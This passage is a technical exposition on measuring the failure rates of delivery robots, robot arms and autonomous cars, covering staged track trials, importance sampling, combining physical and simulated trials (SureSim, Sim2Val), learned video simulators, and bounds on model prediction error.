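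AutoEval, which Zhou, Atreya and colleagues introduced in 2025, removes most of the human work from physical trials. Researchers submit policies to a queue, and a robot at a fixed station runs them day and night. A trained model judges from camera images whether each run succeeded, and a separate policy then moves the objects back. The station, tasks and scoring are therefore the same for everyone. But the method only suits tasks that a robot can undo, which excludes tasks such as slicing apples. If the reset leaves an object slightly out of place, the next trial's starting position depends on the previous trial, so the trials are no longer independent.

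Automatic scoring limits how low a failure rate the station can measure. Suppose the scoring model marks 2% of successes as failures and 2% of failures as successes. A policy that fails in 1% of runs will then appear to fail in about 3%, and running more trials will make that estimate more precise without bringing it closer to 1%. People can correct the estimate by re-scoring a random sample of both the apparent successes and the apparent failures, but this takes some of the labour that automation saved.

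## Staging rare and dangerous situations on a test track

Random crossings from real deliveries are the right sample for estimating the D2's failure rate, but most of them are uneventful. Suppose a car pulls out from behind a parked van in 1 crossing in 100, and the D2 fails in 1 in 50 of those. A tester on the street will see that kind of failure about once in 5,000 crossings. On a closed track, the tester can stage the situation in every run, using a real van and a dummy car on a remote-controlled platform, and will see the failure about once in 50 runs without anyone getting hurt. The tester can also repeat the exact crossing in which the robot failed, which is hardly possible in traffic.

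However, track results, like any results from hand-picked trials, do not measure how often a robot fails in real use. A 98% pass rate in the hidden-car trials does not mean that the robot fails in 2% of its deliveries, and another team that parks the van two metres further back might report 99.9% for the same robot.

### Weighting each class by its share of real use

To recover a failure rate, the tester sorts crossings into classes and weights each class by its share of the operational profile. Zhao and colleagues write this as

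θ = Σ θᵢ Opᵢ

where θᵢ is the failure probability in class *i* and Opᵢ is that class's share of real use.

| Class of crossing | Failure probability | Share of real crossings | Failures added per 1,000 crossings |
|---|---|---|---|
| Traffic lights | 1 in 10,000 | 70% | 0.07 |
| No lights, clear view | 1 in 2,000 | 29% | 0.145 |
| Car hidden behind a parked vehicle | 1 in 50 | 1% | 0.20 |
| All crossings | | 100% | 0.415 |

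This D2 meets the claim of fewer than 1 failure in 1,000, although the rarest class accounts for nearly half its failures. A tester who ran the same number of trials in each class and simply counted failures would get about 6.9 failures per 1,000, about 17 times its failure rate in use.

If hidden cars turn up in 5% of crossings and clear-view crossings make up only 25%, the failure rate rises to 1.2 per 1,000 and the D2 no longer meets its claim. An error of the same size between traffic-light and clear-view crossings would have little effect. With 66% of crossings at traffic lights and 33% in clear view, the rate is 0.43 per 1,000. Moving a share δ from class *j* to class *i* changes the failure rate by δ(θᵢ − θⱼ), so the share of the class where the robot fails most needs the most careful measurement. Measuring it precisely takes a lot of data when the class is rare. If a log of 1,000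 crossings contains ten hidden cars, the true share could be anywhere from about 0.5% to 1.8%.

Staged trials don't remove the need for ordinary ones. After 1,000 crossings at traffic lights without a failure, the failure probability there could still be 3 in 1,000. If such crossings make up 70% of the total, they alone could add 2.1 failures per 1,000 crossings overall, twice what the claim allows.

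The mix of cases within each class also matters. Zhao and colleagues note that testers usually generate these cases by a more "efficient" method, such as searching for hard ones, rather than in proportion to how often each occurs. If the dummy car always pulls out at 50 km/h, while most real drivers pull out at 10 km/h, the figure of 1 in 50 is too high.

### Importance sampling

Importance sampling applies the same correction to individual cases. The tester runs dangerous cases more often than they occur, then gives each outcome a weight:

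estimated failure rate = (1/n) Σ W(xᵢ) I(xᵢ), with W(x) = P(x)/q(x)

P(x) is how often case *x* occurs in real use, q(x) is how often it occurs in the test, and I(x) is 1 if the robot fails and 0 if it does not.

Suppose the D2's tester runs 2,000 crossings, half with a hidden car and half drawn at random from crossings without one. Crossings with a hidden car make up 1% of real crossings and 50% of the test, so each gets a weight of 0.01/0.5 = 0.02. Each of the others gets 0.99/0.5 = 1.98. If the robot fails 20 times, always with a hidden car, the raw failure rate is 10 per 1,000 crossings and the weighted rate is 0.2 per 1,000.

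The true rate is still 0.415. The weighted estimate is too low because no ordinary crossing failed, as will happen in about 80% of such tests. A single ordinary failure would have raised the estimate to 1.19 per 1,000. These errors average out over many repetitions, so statisticians call the method unbiased, but a tester who runs it once can be wrong by a factor of two or three. The estimate needs an uncertainty range that allows for ordinary failures the test was too short to include.

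Wrong weights cause an error that more trials won't remove. If the tester believes hidden cars occur in 0.2% of crossings instead of 1%, the weight drops to 0.004 and the 20 failures add up to only 0.04 per 1,000. Cases the tester never stages are worse, because they have no weight. The method is unbiased only if every case that can occur and cause a failure has some chance of appearing in the test.

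Driving is harder still because a trip is a long series of moves by other road users, and its weight is the product of the ratios for every move. If each ratio is 5% too high, the weight after 100 moves is about 130 times too high. Even correct ratios can multiply into a few enormous weights that dominate the estimate. *Curse of rarity for autonomous vehicles* (2024) describes this variance as a severe inefficiency that has confined many methods to short scenes with few vehicles. Feng, Yan and colleagues avoided this problem in *Intelligent driving intelligence test for autonomous vehicles with naturalistic and adversarial environment* (2021) by letting the simulated drivers behave naturally nearly all the time and changing only a few moves, so nearly all the ratios are exactly 1.

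### Using simulation to choose the track cases

Time on a test track is limited, so testers have to choose which cases to run there. In *Formal Scenario-Based Testing of Autonomous Vehicles* (2020), Fremont, Kim and colleagues used simulation to make that choice. They wrote a formal description of the scenario and of what counts as safe, and software generated 1,294 variations and ran them in a simulator. They then picked seven and repeated them with a real autonomous car, in 23 runs.

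| Result in simulation | Track runs | Safe on the track | Unsafe on the track |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unsafe | 8 | 3 | 5 (one collision) |
| Safe | 15 | 14 | 1 |

If the simulated result had no bearing on the real one, a split at least this uneven would occur less than 1% of the time. Simulation was therefore a good guide to where the car would get into trouble, and it was much cheaper than testing over a thousand cases on the track.

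It is less clear how well simulation predicts results on the track. Simulated failures recurred in five of eight track runs (62.5%), but with so few runs the true rate could be anywhere from 24% to 91%. The 23 runs in total covered only seven cases, so they give less information than 23 independent trials would. Because the team chose those seven cases, the percentages don't carry over to the other 1,287.

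The one unsafe run among the simulated passes deserves more attention than the three false alarms. A false alarm costs an afternoon on the track. A missed failure may never get a physical trial at all, and most of what a competent robot does in real use will be situations that it passes in simulation. Fifteen runs with one failure are compatible with a true rate as high as 28%, so they can't justify skipping physical trials of the cases that looked safe. (The next section explains how to certify a simulator by its failure estimates.)

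### A real car among simulated traffic

Feng, Sun and colleagues (2023) used importance sampling in track tests in *Dense reinforcement learning for safety validation of autonomous vehicles*. A Lincoln MKZ running Autoware, an open-source driving system, drove alone on a 4-kilometre highway track and at Mcity, the University of Michigan's mock town, while a computer surrounded it with virtual cars that reacted to its movements. The virtual cars mostly drove like the people in recorded traffic, but at selected moments one made a dangerous move, such as cutting in.

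A neural network determined when and how often to stage dangerous situations. Training it was hard because most driving is uneventful, so the team deleted the uneventful moments from the training data. In one training problem, this removed 99.3% of time steps. The network's reward depended on how precise the final crash estimate was, not on how many crashes the network caused.

Making a test more dangerous doesn't necessarily make it more accurate. In another version, the team trained the network on the traffic it was generating. Crashes became much more frequent during training, but the resulting test underestimated the car's crash rate.

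Before the track tests, the team checked the method on simulated 400-metre highway drives. In the dangerous traffic, the car crashed in 3.21 of every 1,000 drives, about 20,000 times as often as in natural traffic. After weighting, the two rates agreed to within the precision of the test.

The aim was to estimate the crash rate to within 30%, with 90% confidence. Reaching that precision through ordinary driving takes about 30 crashes, so the number of drives needed is about 30 divided by the crash rate per drive.

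| Test | Drives needed in natural traffic | Drives needed with the method | Reduction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simulated two-lane highway | 190 million | 91,000 | 2,100 times |
| Real car, highway track | 25 million | 156 | 160,000 times |
| Real car, Mcity | 21 million | 117 | 180,000 times |

Feng and colleagues summarise this as a speed-up of 1,000 to 100,000 times. The left-hand figures for the tracks must have been calculated, since nobody can drive a car round a track 25 million times. The saving is still large enough for a university to measure the crash rate of a physical car.

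The paper calls its estimated rate unbiased, but only in the sense that it matches, on average, the rate the same car would have in the simulated natural traffic. If the simulated drivers are more patient than real ones, the estimate from 156 drives will reproduce that error. The method also varied only the other vehicles and the road layout, not the weather.

The trials also did not test whether the car's sensors would detect a real vehicle. The tyres, brakes, steering and onboard computer were real, with all their delays, but the other vehicles were virtual and reflected no laser light or radar. The trials could therefore show that the car brakes too late for a vehicle its computer has registered, but the crash rate leaves out every accident that begins with the sensors missing something.

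### The Mcity safety assessment

The same laboratory has built these methods into an assessment that outside testers can run without access to a car's software. *Behavioral Safety Assessment towards Large-scale Deployment of Autonomous Vehicles* (Liu, Yan and colleagues, 2025) presented the original version. In October 2026 the team extended it in two papers with the same title (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2026). *Part I* describes the method, and *Part II* reports the results. The assessment has two tests, and the team did most of the work on both in simulation.

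| Test and vehicle | What was physical | What was not | Result in 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Competency test, Autoware | Nothing | Car, road and traffic | Passed 6 of 14 skills |
| Competency test, Tesla Model 3 | Car, sensors and track, with a dummy car and a dummy child on robot platforms | Nothing | Passed 10 of 10 cases |
| Driving test, Autoware | Nothing | Car, road and traffic | 3.01 crashes per 1,000 miles |
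| Driving test, Lincoln MKZ with Autoware | Car, track and traffic signals | Other vehicles, whose exact positions went straight to the software | Several crashes, no rate |

The *competency test* resembles a human driving test. It covers 14 skills, such as responding to a car that cuts in, across 783 cases. The testers run each case three times, and the car fails a skill if it collides even once. They grade cases by how hard the car must brake or swerve compared with human drivers, and drop those that are trivial or impossible. They include less extreme cases too, partly because one study found that over 90% of autonomous-vehicle crashes involved no unusual road conditions or dangerous behaviour beforehand.

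Autoware hit the pedestrian in 79% of runs in which one crossed away from a crosswalk. The test leaves out easy encounters and includes more high-risk cases, so this alarming rate doesn't mean that the car would hit 79% of jaywalkers. The overall score can't be generalized beyond the test either. Autoware passed 6 of 14 skills in both 2025 and 2026, but not the same six. It failed the cut-in test in 2025 and passed it in 2026, while the unprotected left turn went from a pass to a fail. The test cases also changed between the two years, with the left-turn test growing from 53 cases to 91.

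When a car passes every case, Liu and colleagues calculate a confidence level by assuming that the car would also pass similar cases, with a wider margin around easy cases than around hard ones. In their worked example, they set the probability of a failure within that margin to zero. The confidence level therefore measures how much of the range the tested cases cover, assuming there are no failures between them.

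The other half of the assessment, the *driving test*, found a failure that was hidden in this way. The car drives whole laps of Mcity among traffic from a simulator described in *TeraSim* (Sun, Yan and colleagues, 2025). The simulator makes road users misbehave under certain conditions. For example, a driver within 20 metres of a much slower car may fail to slow down. At one small roundabout, Autoware froze only when another car edged in at one particular relative position. Its developers fixed the fault after the team reported it.

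The driving test also produces a crash rate. In about 3,500 simulated laps, Autoware's weighted rate was about 1,000 times that of human drivers in Michigan. Modest errors in the simulator could hardly change the conclusion that Autoware crashes more often, but a result close to the human rate would need stronger evidence that the simulator is accurate. The simulated human drivers crashed 2.93 times per million miles, compared with 3.00 in Michigan's records, and Liu and colleagues take this as confirmation that the simulator is realistic. But the team had tuned the simulated drivers' mistakes to those same records, so the agreement isn't an independent check. The analysis also excluded laps in which the car got stuck, according to the 2025 paper, whereas a robot stuck in the road is a failure under the D2's claim.

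In the physical trials, the Tesla, running Full Self-Driving version 12.5.5, faced five cases with a left-turning car and five with a child crossing the road, at about 20 mph. Autoware faced 132 cases for the same two skills in simulation. The testers added only a GPS unit to the Tesla, and the car had to detect the dummies with its own cameras, so this was the only part of the assessment that tested a complete vehicle. Even if the ten cases were a random sample, passing all of them would not rule out a failure rate of one in four. Liu and colleagues present the track trials as a demonstration that the procedure works on real cars, and the trials cannot support a broader conclusion.

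### When ordinary driving finds more faults

Engineers use staged tests to find and fix faults as well as to measure performance. Zhao and colleagues show that whether hard cases are better than ordinary driving for finding a fault depends on where the fault is.

Their model has one fault, which makes the machine fail in a share *q* of real situations. If a test reveals the fault, engineers remove it without adding another. After *t* ordinary trials, the expected failure rate is

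q(1 − q)^t

and after chosen trials, with tᵢ of them in class *i*, it is

q ∏ (1 − dᵢ)^tᵢ

where dᵢ is the chance that one trial in class *i* reveals the fault.

If the fault is equally easy to find in every class, chosen trials are better exactly when that chance is higher than *q*. Staging can lower that chance, though testers usually expect it to be higher than *q*. Suppose a smeared lens makes the D2 fail in 1 of every 1,000 ordinary crossings. The fault then has a 37% chance of going undetected in 1,000 ordinary crossings. If the track crew wipes the lens most mornings, so that only 1 staged trial in 5,000 reveals the fault, it has an 82% chance of going undetected in 1,000 staged trials.

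The other case is a fault confined to one class. Zhao and colleagues assume that the tester divides the trials equally among *n* classes and that a trial in the faulty class is as likely to reveal the fault on the track as on the road. Under these assumptions, chosen trials are better if the faulty class makes up far less than 1/*n* of real use, and worse if it makes up far more. The table applies this to 1,000 trials and ten classes. Each of its two faults causes 1 failure in 2,000 real crossings.

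| Where the fault is | Chance it survives 1,000 ordinary trials | Chance it survives 100 staged trials in each class | Chance it survives 500 ordinary and 500 staged trials |
|---|---|---|---|
| A class with 1% of real crossings, where the robot fails 1 time in 20 | 61% | 0.6% | 6% |
| A class with 50% of real crossings, where the robot fails 1 time in 1,000 | 61% | 90% | 74% |

With equal staging, the common class gets 100 trials instead of the 500 it would get in ordinary driving. The tester doesn't know in advance which kind of fault the robot has, so the mixed budget in the last column is a sensible hedge. It performs only slightly worse against the rare fault and avoids the worst result against the common one.

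The number of faults found is a poor way to judge either method. Zhao and colleagues warn that a search for hard cases may turn up mostly faults that each appear once in 5,000 years. Fixing a thousand of those would prevent only as many failures as fixing one fault that appears every five years.

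## Combining a few physical trials with many simulated ones

A team testing a robot arm may be able to run a few dozen physical trials and thousands of simulated ones. The physical trials measure the real robot's performance, but there are too few of them for a precise estimate. The simulated trials give a precise estimate of how the robot performs in simulation, which may differ from how it performs in reality. *Prediction-powered inference* combines the two kinds of data. Statisticians developed it for problems such as sorting galaxies by shape, where people label a few images and a computer model labels the rest. Badithela and colleagues apply it to robots in a method called SureSim, in which simulated outcomes replace the model's labels.

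### Correcting the simulated average

The tester draws situations at random from the operational profile. Some of them become paired trials, and the rest run only in simulation. The average difference within the pairs then corrects the simulated average:

estimate = (1/N) Σ f(X′ⱼ) + (1/n) Σ [Yᵢ − f(Xᵢ)]

Here Yᵢ is the physical outcome in situation Xᵢ, f(Xᵢ) is the simulated outcome in the same situation, *n* is the number of pairs, and *N* is the number of extra simulated situations X′ⱼ. Suppose an arm has these results in 60 paired trials:

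| | Success in simulation | Failure in simulation |
|---|---|---|
| Physical success | 39 | 3 |
| Physical failure | 9 | 9 |

In 60 situations tested both physically and in simulation, the arm succeeds in 42 physical trials (70%) and 48 simulated ones (80%). In 1,000 more simulated situations it succeeds 76% of the time, so its estimated physical success rate is 0.76 + (0.70 − 0.80) = 0.66. The estimate is below 70% because the arm's higher simulated success rate in the 60 paired situations suggests that they were slightly easier than average.

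The simulator's bias cancels. If its success rate is ten percentage points too high on average, the first term is ten points too high and the second is ten points too low. This holds for any *f*, because E[f] + E[Y − f] = E[Y]. A valid interval around the estimate therefore covers the physical success rate with the stated confidence even if the simulator is badly wrong, though the interval will be wider.

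SureSim calculates the interval by betting against each candidate success rate, much like the running bets used to compare policies, and its guarantee holds for small samples. Another version calculates separate intervals for the two terms and adds them, which wastes information. In the example, a normal approximation gives these 95% intervals:

| Method | Interval for the physical success rate |
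|---|---|
| 60 physical trials alone | 58% to 82% |
| Both terms in one interval | 55% to 77% |
| Separate intervals, added together | 51% to 81% |

The bias cancels only if all the situations come from one distribution. If the paired trials use mugs and the extra simulations include wine glasses, the estimate falls because glasses are harder to grasp, even if the robot will only handle mugs. The tester also has to choose the situations for physical trials at random rather than pick ones that are easy to set up.

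### How much a simulator can save

The 1,000 extra simulations in the example add almost no precision, because the paired differences vary nearly as much as the physical outcomes. The physical outcomes have a variance of 0.7 × 0.3 = 0.21, and the paired differences have a variance of 12/60 − 0.1² = 0.19. The 60 pairs and 1,000 simulations together give about the same precision as 63 physical trials.

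Luo, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Sim2Val*, get more out of the same data by giving the simulator a weight β:

estimate = (physical average) + β × (average of extra simulations − average of paired simulations)

Setting β = 0 ignores the simulator, and setting β = 1 gives the earlier formula. The variance is lowest when β = N/(N + n) × Cov(Y, f)/Var(f). Compared with β = 0, this reduces the variance by a fraction N/(N + n) × ρ², where ρ is the correlation between physical and simulated outcomes in the same situation. In the example, ρ is 0.49 and the best β is 0.53. The estimate becomes 0.68, and its variance falls by 23%, close to the 24% (ρ²) that unlimited simulation would give. Reaching the same precision without the simulator would take about 78 physical trials.

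The next table shows the effect of unlimited simulation when physical and simulated outcomes have the same variance. The percentage reduction in variance equals the percentage of physical trials that the tester saves.

| Correlation within pairs | Variance with full weight (β = 1) | Variance with the best weight |
|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 40% higher | 9% lower |
| 0.5 | Unchanged | 25% lower |
| 0.7 | 40% lower | 49% lower |
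| 0.9 | 80% lower | 81% lower |

The correlation between real and simulated results varies greatly between applications. Luo and colleagues compared 138 real drives through intersections with simulated reconstructions of those drives, and added 781 simulated drives. For the closest distance to another vehicle, the correlation was above 0.99 and the variance of the estimate fell by 83%. Matching that precision with real drives alone would have taken about 807 drives.

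For a four-legged robot following speed commands, the correlation was only 0.07, and 400 extra simulations cut the variance by 0.3%. The team then used 50 of its 200 paired trials to fit a correction based on the commanded speed, which raised the correlation to 0.62. The paper says this gain is equivalent to running 38% more physical tests, but that figure seems to leave out the trials used for fitting. The reported variances imply a gain of about 6%.

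The tester also has to estimate the best weight from the data, which adds statistical error. Badithela and colleagues point out that Sim2Val's intervals have no guarantee for small samples. They checked this with two versions of a simulator, using one as "reality" so they could calculate the true average. As they added simulations, the Sim2Val intervals contained that average less often.

### The SureSim experiments

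Badithela and colleagues tested two policies on a robot arm, using about 120 objects, mostly toy kitchen items. They made a 3D model of each object from a photograph and reproduced the arm, cameras, table and background in simulation. Each analysis used 60 paired trials and a 90% confidence level. They gave partial scores, such as 0.5 for grasping the object without putting it down correctly.

The first policy was trained only to put a tomato on a plate, and the test measured how well it handled other objects. The correlation between simulated and physical results was about 0.7. Adding 700 extra simulations narrowed the interval from 18.7 to 16 percentage points, which would have taken over 25% more effort with physical trials alone. The second policy, π0, was trained on seven objects. Its correlation was 0.59, and SureSim reduced the number of physical trials needed by over 20%.

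Averaging several simulations for each physical trial is worth copying. A physical robot can succeed and then fail from what looks like the same starting position, so even an excellent simulator can't predict every outcome. For each physical starting position, the team ran 20 simulations from points within a 2-centimetre square and averaged the scores, which reduced random variation in the simulated half of each pair. The paired differences had 48% less variance than the physical scores for the first policy and 35% less for π0, almost exactly what the best weight would have achieved. The number of physical trials needed fell by a smaller percentage, probably because an interval guaranteed for small samples has to be wider.

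In the case mentioned earlier, where simulated results did not help predict the real ones, π0 started from only the three easier positions. Its average physical score was 0.98, so there was hardly any variation to predict. The paired differences had twice the variance of the physical scores. More simulations cannot compensate for that, so a tester would do better to use the physical trials alone.

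The experiments only approximately satisfy the assumption of one distribution. The extra simulations used objects from a digital library, because no collection yet offers thousands of objects in both physical and digital form. In the successful π0 test, the average simulated score was 0.82 for the paired objects and 0.77 for the library objects. If the library objects are harder, that difference lowers the method's estimate, which is about 0.78 although the physical average was 0.825. A tester can detect this problem by comparing the two simulated averages before trusting the result.

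### When pairing is impractical

To pair a trial, the tester has to reproduce the physical situation in the simulator, which may require measuring the position of every object. *X4Val* (Luo, Watson and colleagues, 2026) avoids this by training a neural network to predict the outcome from easily collected information, such as a photograph of the starting arrangement. The network can train on data from simulations, earlier software versions or other places. Its predictions then replace *f* in the estimate, and any bias cancels as before. The trials used to correct a network's predictions must not be in that network's training data.

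In one test, a physical arm stacked blocks 100 times. The network had first learned from 5,000 simulated attempts by a different policy, and the team also photographed 200 starting arrangements that the arm never attempted. Estimates made this way varied less than the plain average of the physical trials. In driving tests on recorded and simulated data, using results from the United States reduced the variance of an estimate for Germany by 15% to 20%, and using results from five earlier versions of a policy reduced the variance of an estimate for the newest version by 38%. The training data can come from elsewhere, but the photographs and physical trials must come from the conditions in which the robot will work.

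*Betting for Sim-to-Real Performance Certificates* (Chen and Weng, 2026) uses simulators only to set the stakes in a running bet like the one described earlier. The bet is against each candidate success rate μ, and each physical outcome y multiplies the fortune by 1 + λ(y − μ), where λ is the stake. The 95% interval consists of the candidates against which the fortune never reaches 20. Many simulators each predict an average and a variance, and those that have best fitted the physical results so far influence the stake most. Poor simulators lead to poor bets, which widen the interval but don't invalidate it.

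The intervals were on average 32% narrower than those of other valid methods in tests with up to 30 trials, but only 10% narrower in tests with up to 10. SureSim was excluded from that comparison because it could run on only one of the tasks. Replays of earlier tests, including one in which a pendulum struck a robot dog, used no simulator of the robot and took their predictions from invented probability distributions. The narrower intervals in those tests therefore came from better bets rather than from knowledge of the robot. Paired simulation has more potential where the correlation is high, because it can account for differences between trials.

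### Ranking policies and predicting their success rates

Developers often want to know which of several policies is best, and simulators are better at identifying it than at predicting success rates. Studies usually report two measures of agreement across policies. The Pearson correlation is 1 when physical and simulated success rates lie on a rising straight line, even if every simulated rate is half the physical one. The *mean maximum rank violation* measures ranking errors. For each policy, the analyst takes the largest gap in physical success rate between it and any policy that the simulator wrongly ranks above or below it, then averages these gaps over all the policies. If three policies succeed physically in 50%, 60% and 90% of trials and the simulator swaps the first two, the gaps are 0.10, 0.10 and 0, and the average is 0.067.

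A simulator can do well on both measures and still predict the wrong rates. *SimFoundry*, which builds simulated scenes from video, had an average correlation of 0.91 and a rank violation of 0.018 over seven tasks. Yet in its dishware test, described earlier, π0 did far worse in simulation than on the physical robot.

Learned video simulators have the same limitation. They generate the camera images that would follow a robot's actions, without explicitly calculating the physics. In *Evaluating Gemini Robotics Policies in a Veo World Simulator* (Gemini Robotics Team, 2025), Google DeepMind compared such a simulator's predictions with more than 1,600 physical trials. The simulator ranked eight versions of a policy accurately, but the success rates it predicted were too low. In *Persistent Robot World Models* (2026), two learned simulators made the tasks too easy. Because simulators can err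 in either direction, a tester can't apply a standard correction to a new simulator's results.

Learned simulators can overestimate success partly because a generated video can show a robot lifting an object that its gripper missed. *ProWorld* (2026) reduced this error by adding failed attempts to the training data, and reached a correlation of 0.95 over three policies and four tasks. These simulators produce images by removing noise in several steps, and using fewer steps makes them faster but can change how they rank policies. With only two steps, some of the simulators in *Video World Models Need Predictable Latents* (2026) ranked the policy Octo above OpenVLA, the reverse of their order on the physical robot.

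A high correlation is less convincing when it comes from few policies or few physical trials. A simulator that ranked policies at random would put three of them in the right order one time in six. *PlayWorld* (2026) reports a correlation of 0.88 with 20 physical trials per policy, but after 10 successes in 20 trials the true success rate could be anywhere from 27% to 73%. *Beyond Successful Robot Demonstrations* (2026) reports a correlation of 0.98 for six policies over 90 matched sessions. Its simulator was given the sequence of actions for each session and predicted their consequences. This is easier than simulating a policy that reacts to generated images, because one error can then lead to others.

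More simulated trials do improve rankings. *RoboWorld* (2026) simulated RoboArena's tests for eight policies in 100 hours on one graphics processor, and its ranking came closer to the one from physical trials as it ran more simulated trials. *Real-to-Sim Robot Policy Evaluation with Gaussian Splatting Simulation of Soft-Body Interactions* (2025) likewise obtained more stable correlations by averaging over 200 random starting positions.

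But agreement across policies does not show how many physical trials SureSim would save. SureSim works with one policy at a time and needs a simulator that predicts in which situations that policy will fail. Suppose two policies succeed in 90% and 50% of physical trials, and a simulator reproduces both rates exactly but places the failures at random. It ranks the policies correctly, but the correlation within pairs is zero for each policy, so it saves no trials. Conversely, a simulator whose scores are always 0.2 too low gives the wrong rate, but a few pairs are enough to correct it because the paired difference is the same in every trial.

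### Risk estimation fidelity

Zhao and colleagues propose a direct test of whether a simulator gives the right failure rate. They define *risk estimation fidelity* with a tolerance ε and an error level α:

P(|θ̂ˢ − θ̂ʳ| < ε) > 1 − α

Here θ̂ˢ and θ̂ʳ are the failure rates estimated from simulated and real scenarios. The scenarios don't have to be paired, but both sets have to represent the same driving conditions.

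In the paper's example, a car has 17 near misses in 500 road scenarios (3.4%) and 45 in 2,000 simulated ones (2.25%). To pass, the simulator's near-miss rate must be within 2 percentage points of the road rate, with 95% confidence. The estimated rates differ by 1.15 points, with a standard error of 0.88. Under a normal approximation, the probability that the true rates are within 2 points of each other is 83%, so the simulator does not pass.

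Zhao and colleagues then suggest running more simulations. With 102 near misses in 4,000 simulated scenarios, the probability rises to 91%, mostly because the simulated rate happened to move closer to the real one. If it had stayed at 2.25%, even unlimited simulation would have raised the probability to only about 85%, because most of the uncertainty comes from the 500 road scenarios. At the original rates, the tester would need about 2,100 road scenarios for the simulator to pass.

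The next step is to improve the simulator. The new version has 58 near misses in 2,000 scenarios and narrowly passes. But a team that keeps adjusting its simulator and comparing it with the same 500 road scenarios will eventually pass by luck, so the team needs new road data to test the final version.

The certified simulator then runs 50,000 scenarios, which put the simulator's near-miss rate between 2.7% and 3.0%. Adding the 2-point tolerance on each side gives 0.7% to 5.0% for the road, which is wider than the 1.8% to 5.0% from the 500 road scenarios alone. So even when the simulator passes the test, 50,000 simulated scenarios aren't equivalent to 50,000 real ones. Zhao and colleagues say that relying on the simulator also requires evidence about the quality of its physical models and development, but they leave a method for combining that evidence to future work.

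The test has other gaps. Two failure rates can agree even if the failures occur in different scenarios. The test also treats missed hazards and false alarms as equally serious.

Rare failures are the largest difficulty. A D2 that fails once in 1,000 crossings has a 61% chance of completing 500 without a failure. If the simulator also shows no failures, both estimates are zero, the normal approximation gives them no uncertainty, and the simulator passes at any tolerance. It would also pass if the robot failed once in 200 crossings but completed all 500 without a failure, which has an 8% chance. Zhao and colleagues acknowledge that small samples will usually contain no failures when the true rate is very low, and that a simulator can pass because it shares the sample's error. They consider a failed test more informative than a passed one.

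Pairing doesn't remove this difficulty. The D2's physical failure rate is at most the sum of two rates: how often it fails in simulation, and how often it succeeds in simulation but fails the paired physical crossing. A large number of simulated runs can put a very low limit on the first rate, but only paired crossings can limit the second. The tester needs 2,995 pairs without such a failure to show with 95% confidence that the second rate is below 1 in 1,000. Without further assumptions about the simulator, the tester would need the same number of physical crossings with no simulator.

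## Checking the machine against its verified model, before and during operation

Paired trials compare how a whole task ends in simulation and in reality. Engineers can also compare a model with the machine over a fraction of a second at a time. If the model's predictions are never wrong by more than a few millimetres, a controller that tolerates model errors of that size should work on the machine. Engineers can measure these errors before operation, and software on the machine can keep checking them during operation.

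### Measuring the largest prediction error

Akella and colleagues did this with small wheeled robots in the Robotarium, a laboratory at Georgia Tech that outside researchers can use remotely, and with a four-legged robot. They modelled both as a *unicycle*, a point that moves forward at a commanded speed and turns at a commanded rate. For the four-legged robot, this model leaves out the legs entirely. The method has four steps:

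1. Send the robot to a random position, give it a random command and record its position and heading one model step later. A step lasts 0.033 seconds for the wheeled robots and 0.1 seconds for the four-legged one.
2. Measure how far the result is from the model's prediction. After *N* such measurements, keep the largest error, Λ.
3. Enlarge the model by adding a random error of up to Λ at every step.
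4. Run the controller in the enlarged model several hundred times, and accept it if it never fails.

To derive the guarantee for Λ, let *q* be the error size that the machine exceeds in a fraction ε of steps. Λ, the largest of *N* independent measurements, is below *q* only if all of them are, which has probability (1 − ε)^N. So with confidence 1 − (1 − ε)^N, the machine's error exceeds Λ in at most a fraction ε of steps. This has the same form as the rule for tests without failures, so 299 measurements give 95% confidence that the error stays within Λ in at least 99% of steps.

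| | Wheeled robots | Four-legged robot |
|---|---|---|
| Errors measured to find Λ | 600 | 100 |
| Share of steps that Λ covers, with 95% confidence | 99.5% | 97% |
| Task | Reach one of three goals past ten fixed obstacles and three moving robots | Reach a goal past five fixed obstacles |
| Successful physical runs | 40 of 40 | 10 of 10 |
| Lower bound on the success rate from those runs alone | 92.8% | 74.1% |

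The team measured 2,400 errors on the wheeled robots in all, and Λ from the first 600 covered at least 99.5% of them. The controllers also worked on the physical robots without tuning. But the physical runs alone can't establish the 99% success rate that the controllers reached in the enlarged model. To claim that rate for the physical robots, a tester has to rely on the argument that connects them to the model.

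Akella and colleagues tried at least ten sets of controllers for each robot before settling on one that passed, which could mislead a less careful team. If ten controllers each had a true success rate of exactly 99%, there would be about a 40% chance that at least one of them completed 300 simulated runs without a failure. The team ran another 20,000 simulated scenarios with each final controller, which confirmed the result.

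### From one step to a whole run

Λ covers single steps, but the robots in these tests had up to 200 steps to reach a goal. If the steps are independent, the chance that a full 200-step run stays within Λ at the guaranteed percentages is 37% for the wheeled robots and 0.2% for the four-legged one. An error larger than Λ may not cause a collision, but the argument doesn't cover a run that contains such an error. To cover all 200 steps with 95% probability without assuming independence, Λ would have to cover all but 1 in 4,000 steps, which takes about 12,000 measurements.

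The tester could instead treat each whole run as one trial and record its largest error. Then 299 physical runs would be enough to cover 99% of runs. But 299 physical runs without a collision would support a 99% success rate directly, without a model. Single-step measurements are attractive because they are quick and can be reused for many controllers and tasks.

That reuse is valid only if the steps the robot takes in operation resemble the steps in the sample. Suppose Λ is too small for sharp turns at full speed, which make up 1% of random commands. A controller that dodges obstacles might make such turns in 20% of its steps, and Λ would then be too small 20% of the time. Putting the robot on carpet could also change the errors.

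Another weakness is that the method draws the errors it adds to the model uniformly and independently, so they mostly cancel out, whereas real errors often point the same way. Suppose the robot can slip sideways by up to 2 millimetres per step. After 200 steps, random slips would typically put it about 16 millimetres off its line, but a robot that always slips 2 millimetres to the left would be 400 millimetres off, even though both satisfy the same limit. A controller that measures the robot's position accurately can correct either error, but one that estimates position by counting wheel turns would not detect the steady drift.

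### Error limits that depend on the situation

A *simulation-gap function* replaces the single number Λ with a limit γ(x, u) that depends on the machine's state *x* and the command *u*. The limit can be wide for sharp turns and narrow for slow driving in a straight line. In *Towards Mitigating Sim2Real Gaps*, Sangeerth, Lavaei and Jagtap (2024) choose sample states so that every possible state lies within a small distance *r* of one of them. They compare the model with a detailed simulator at each sample state, for every command, and fit a function that is at least as large as every difference they find. Then they add a margin, L × r, where *L* limits how quickly the difference can change between states.

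This addresses all three weaknesses of Λ. The limit applies to every state rather than to a share of random steps, so it doesn't weaken over a long run or depend on how often each command occurs. A designer can also build a controller that tolerates the worst permitted error at every step, even if the error always points the same way. However, *L* is estimated from a finite number of samples, so the paper overstates the result when it calls this a 100% guarantee. If a wheel suddenly starts to slip between two sample states, the estimate may miss it.

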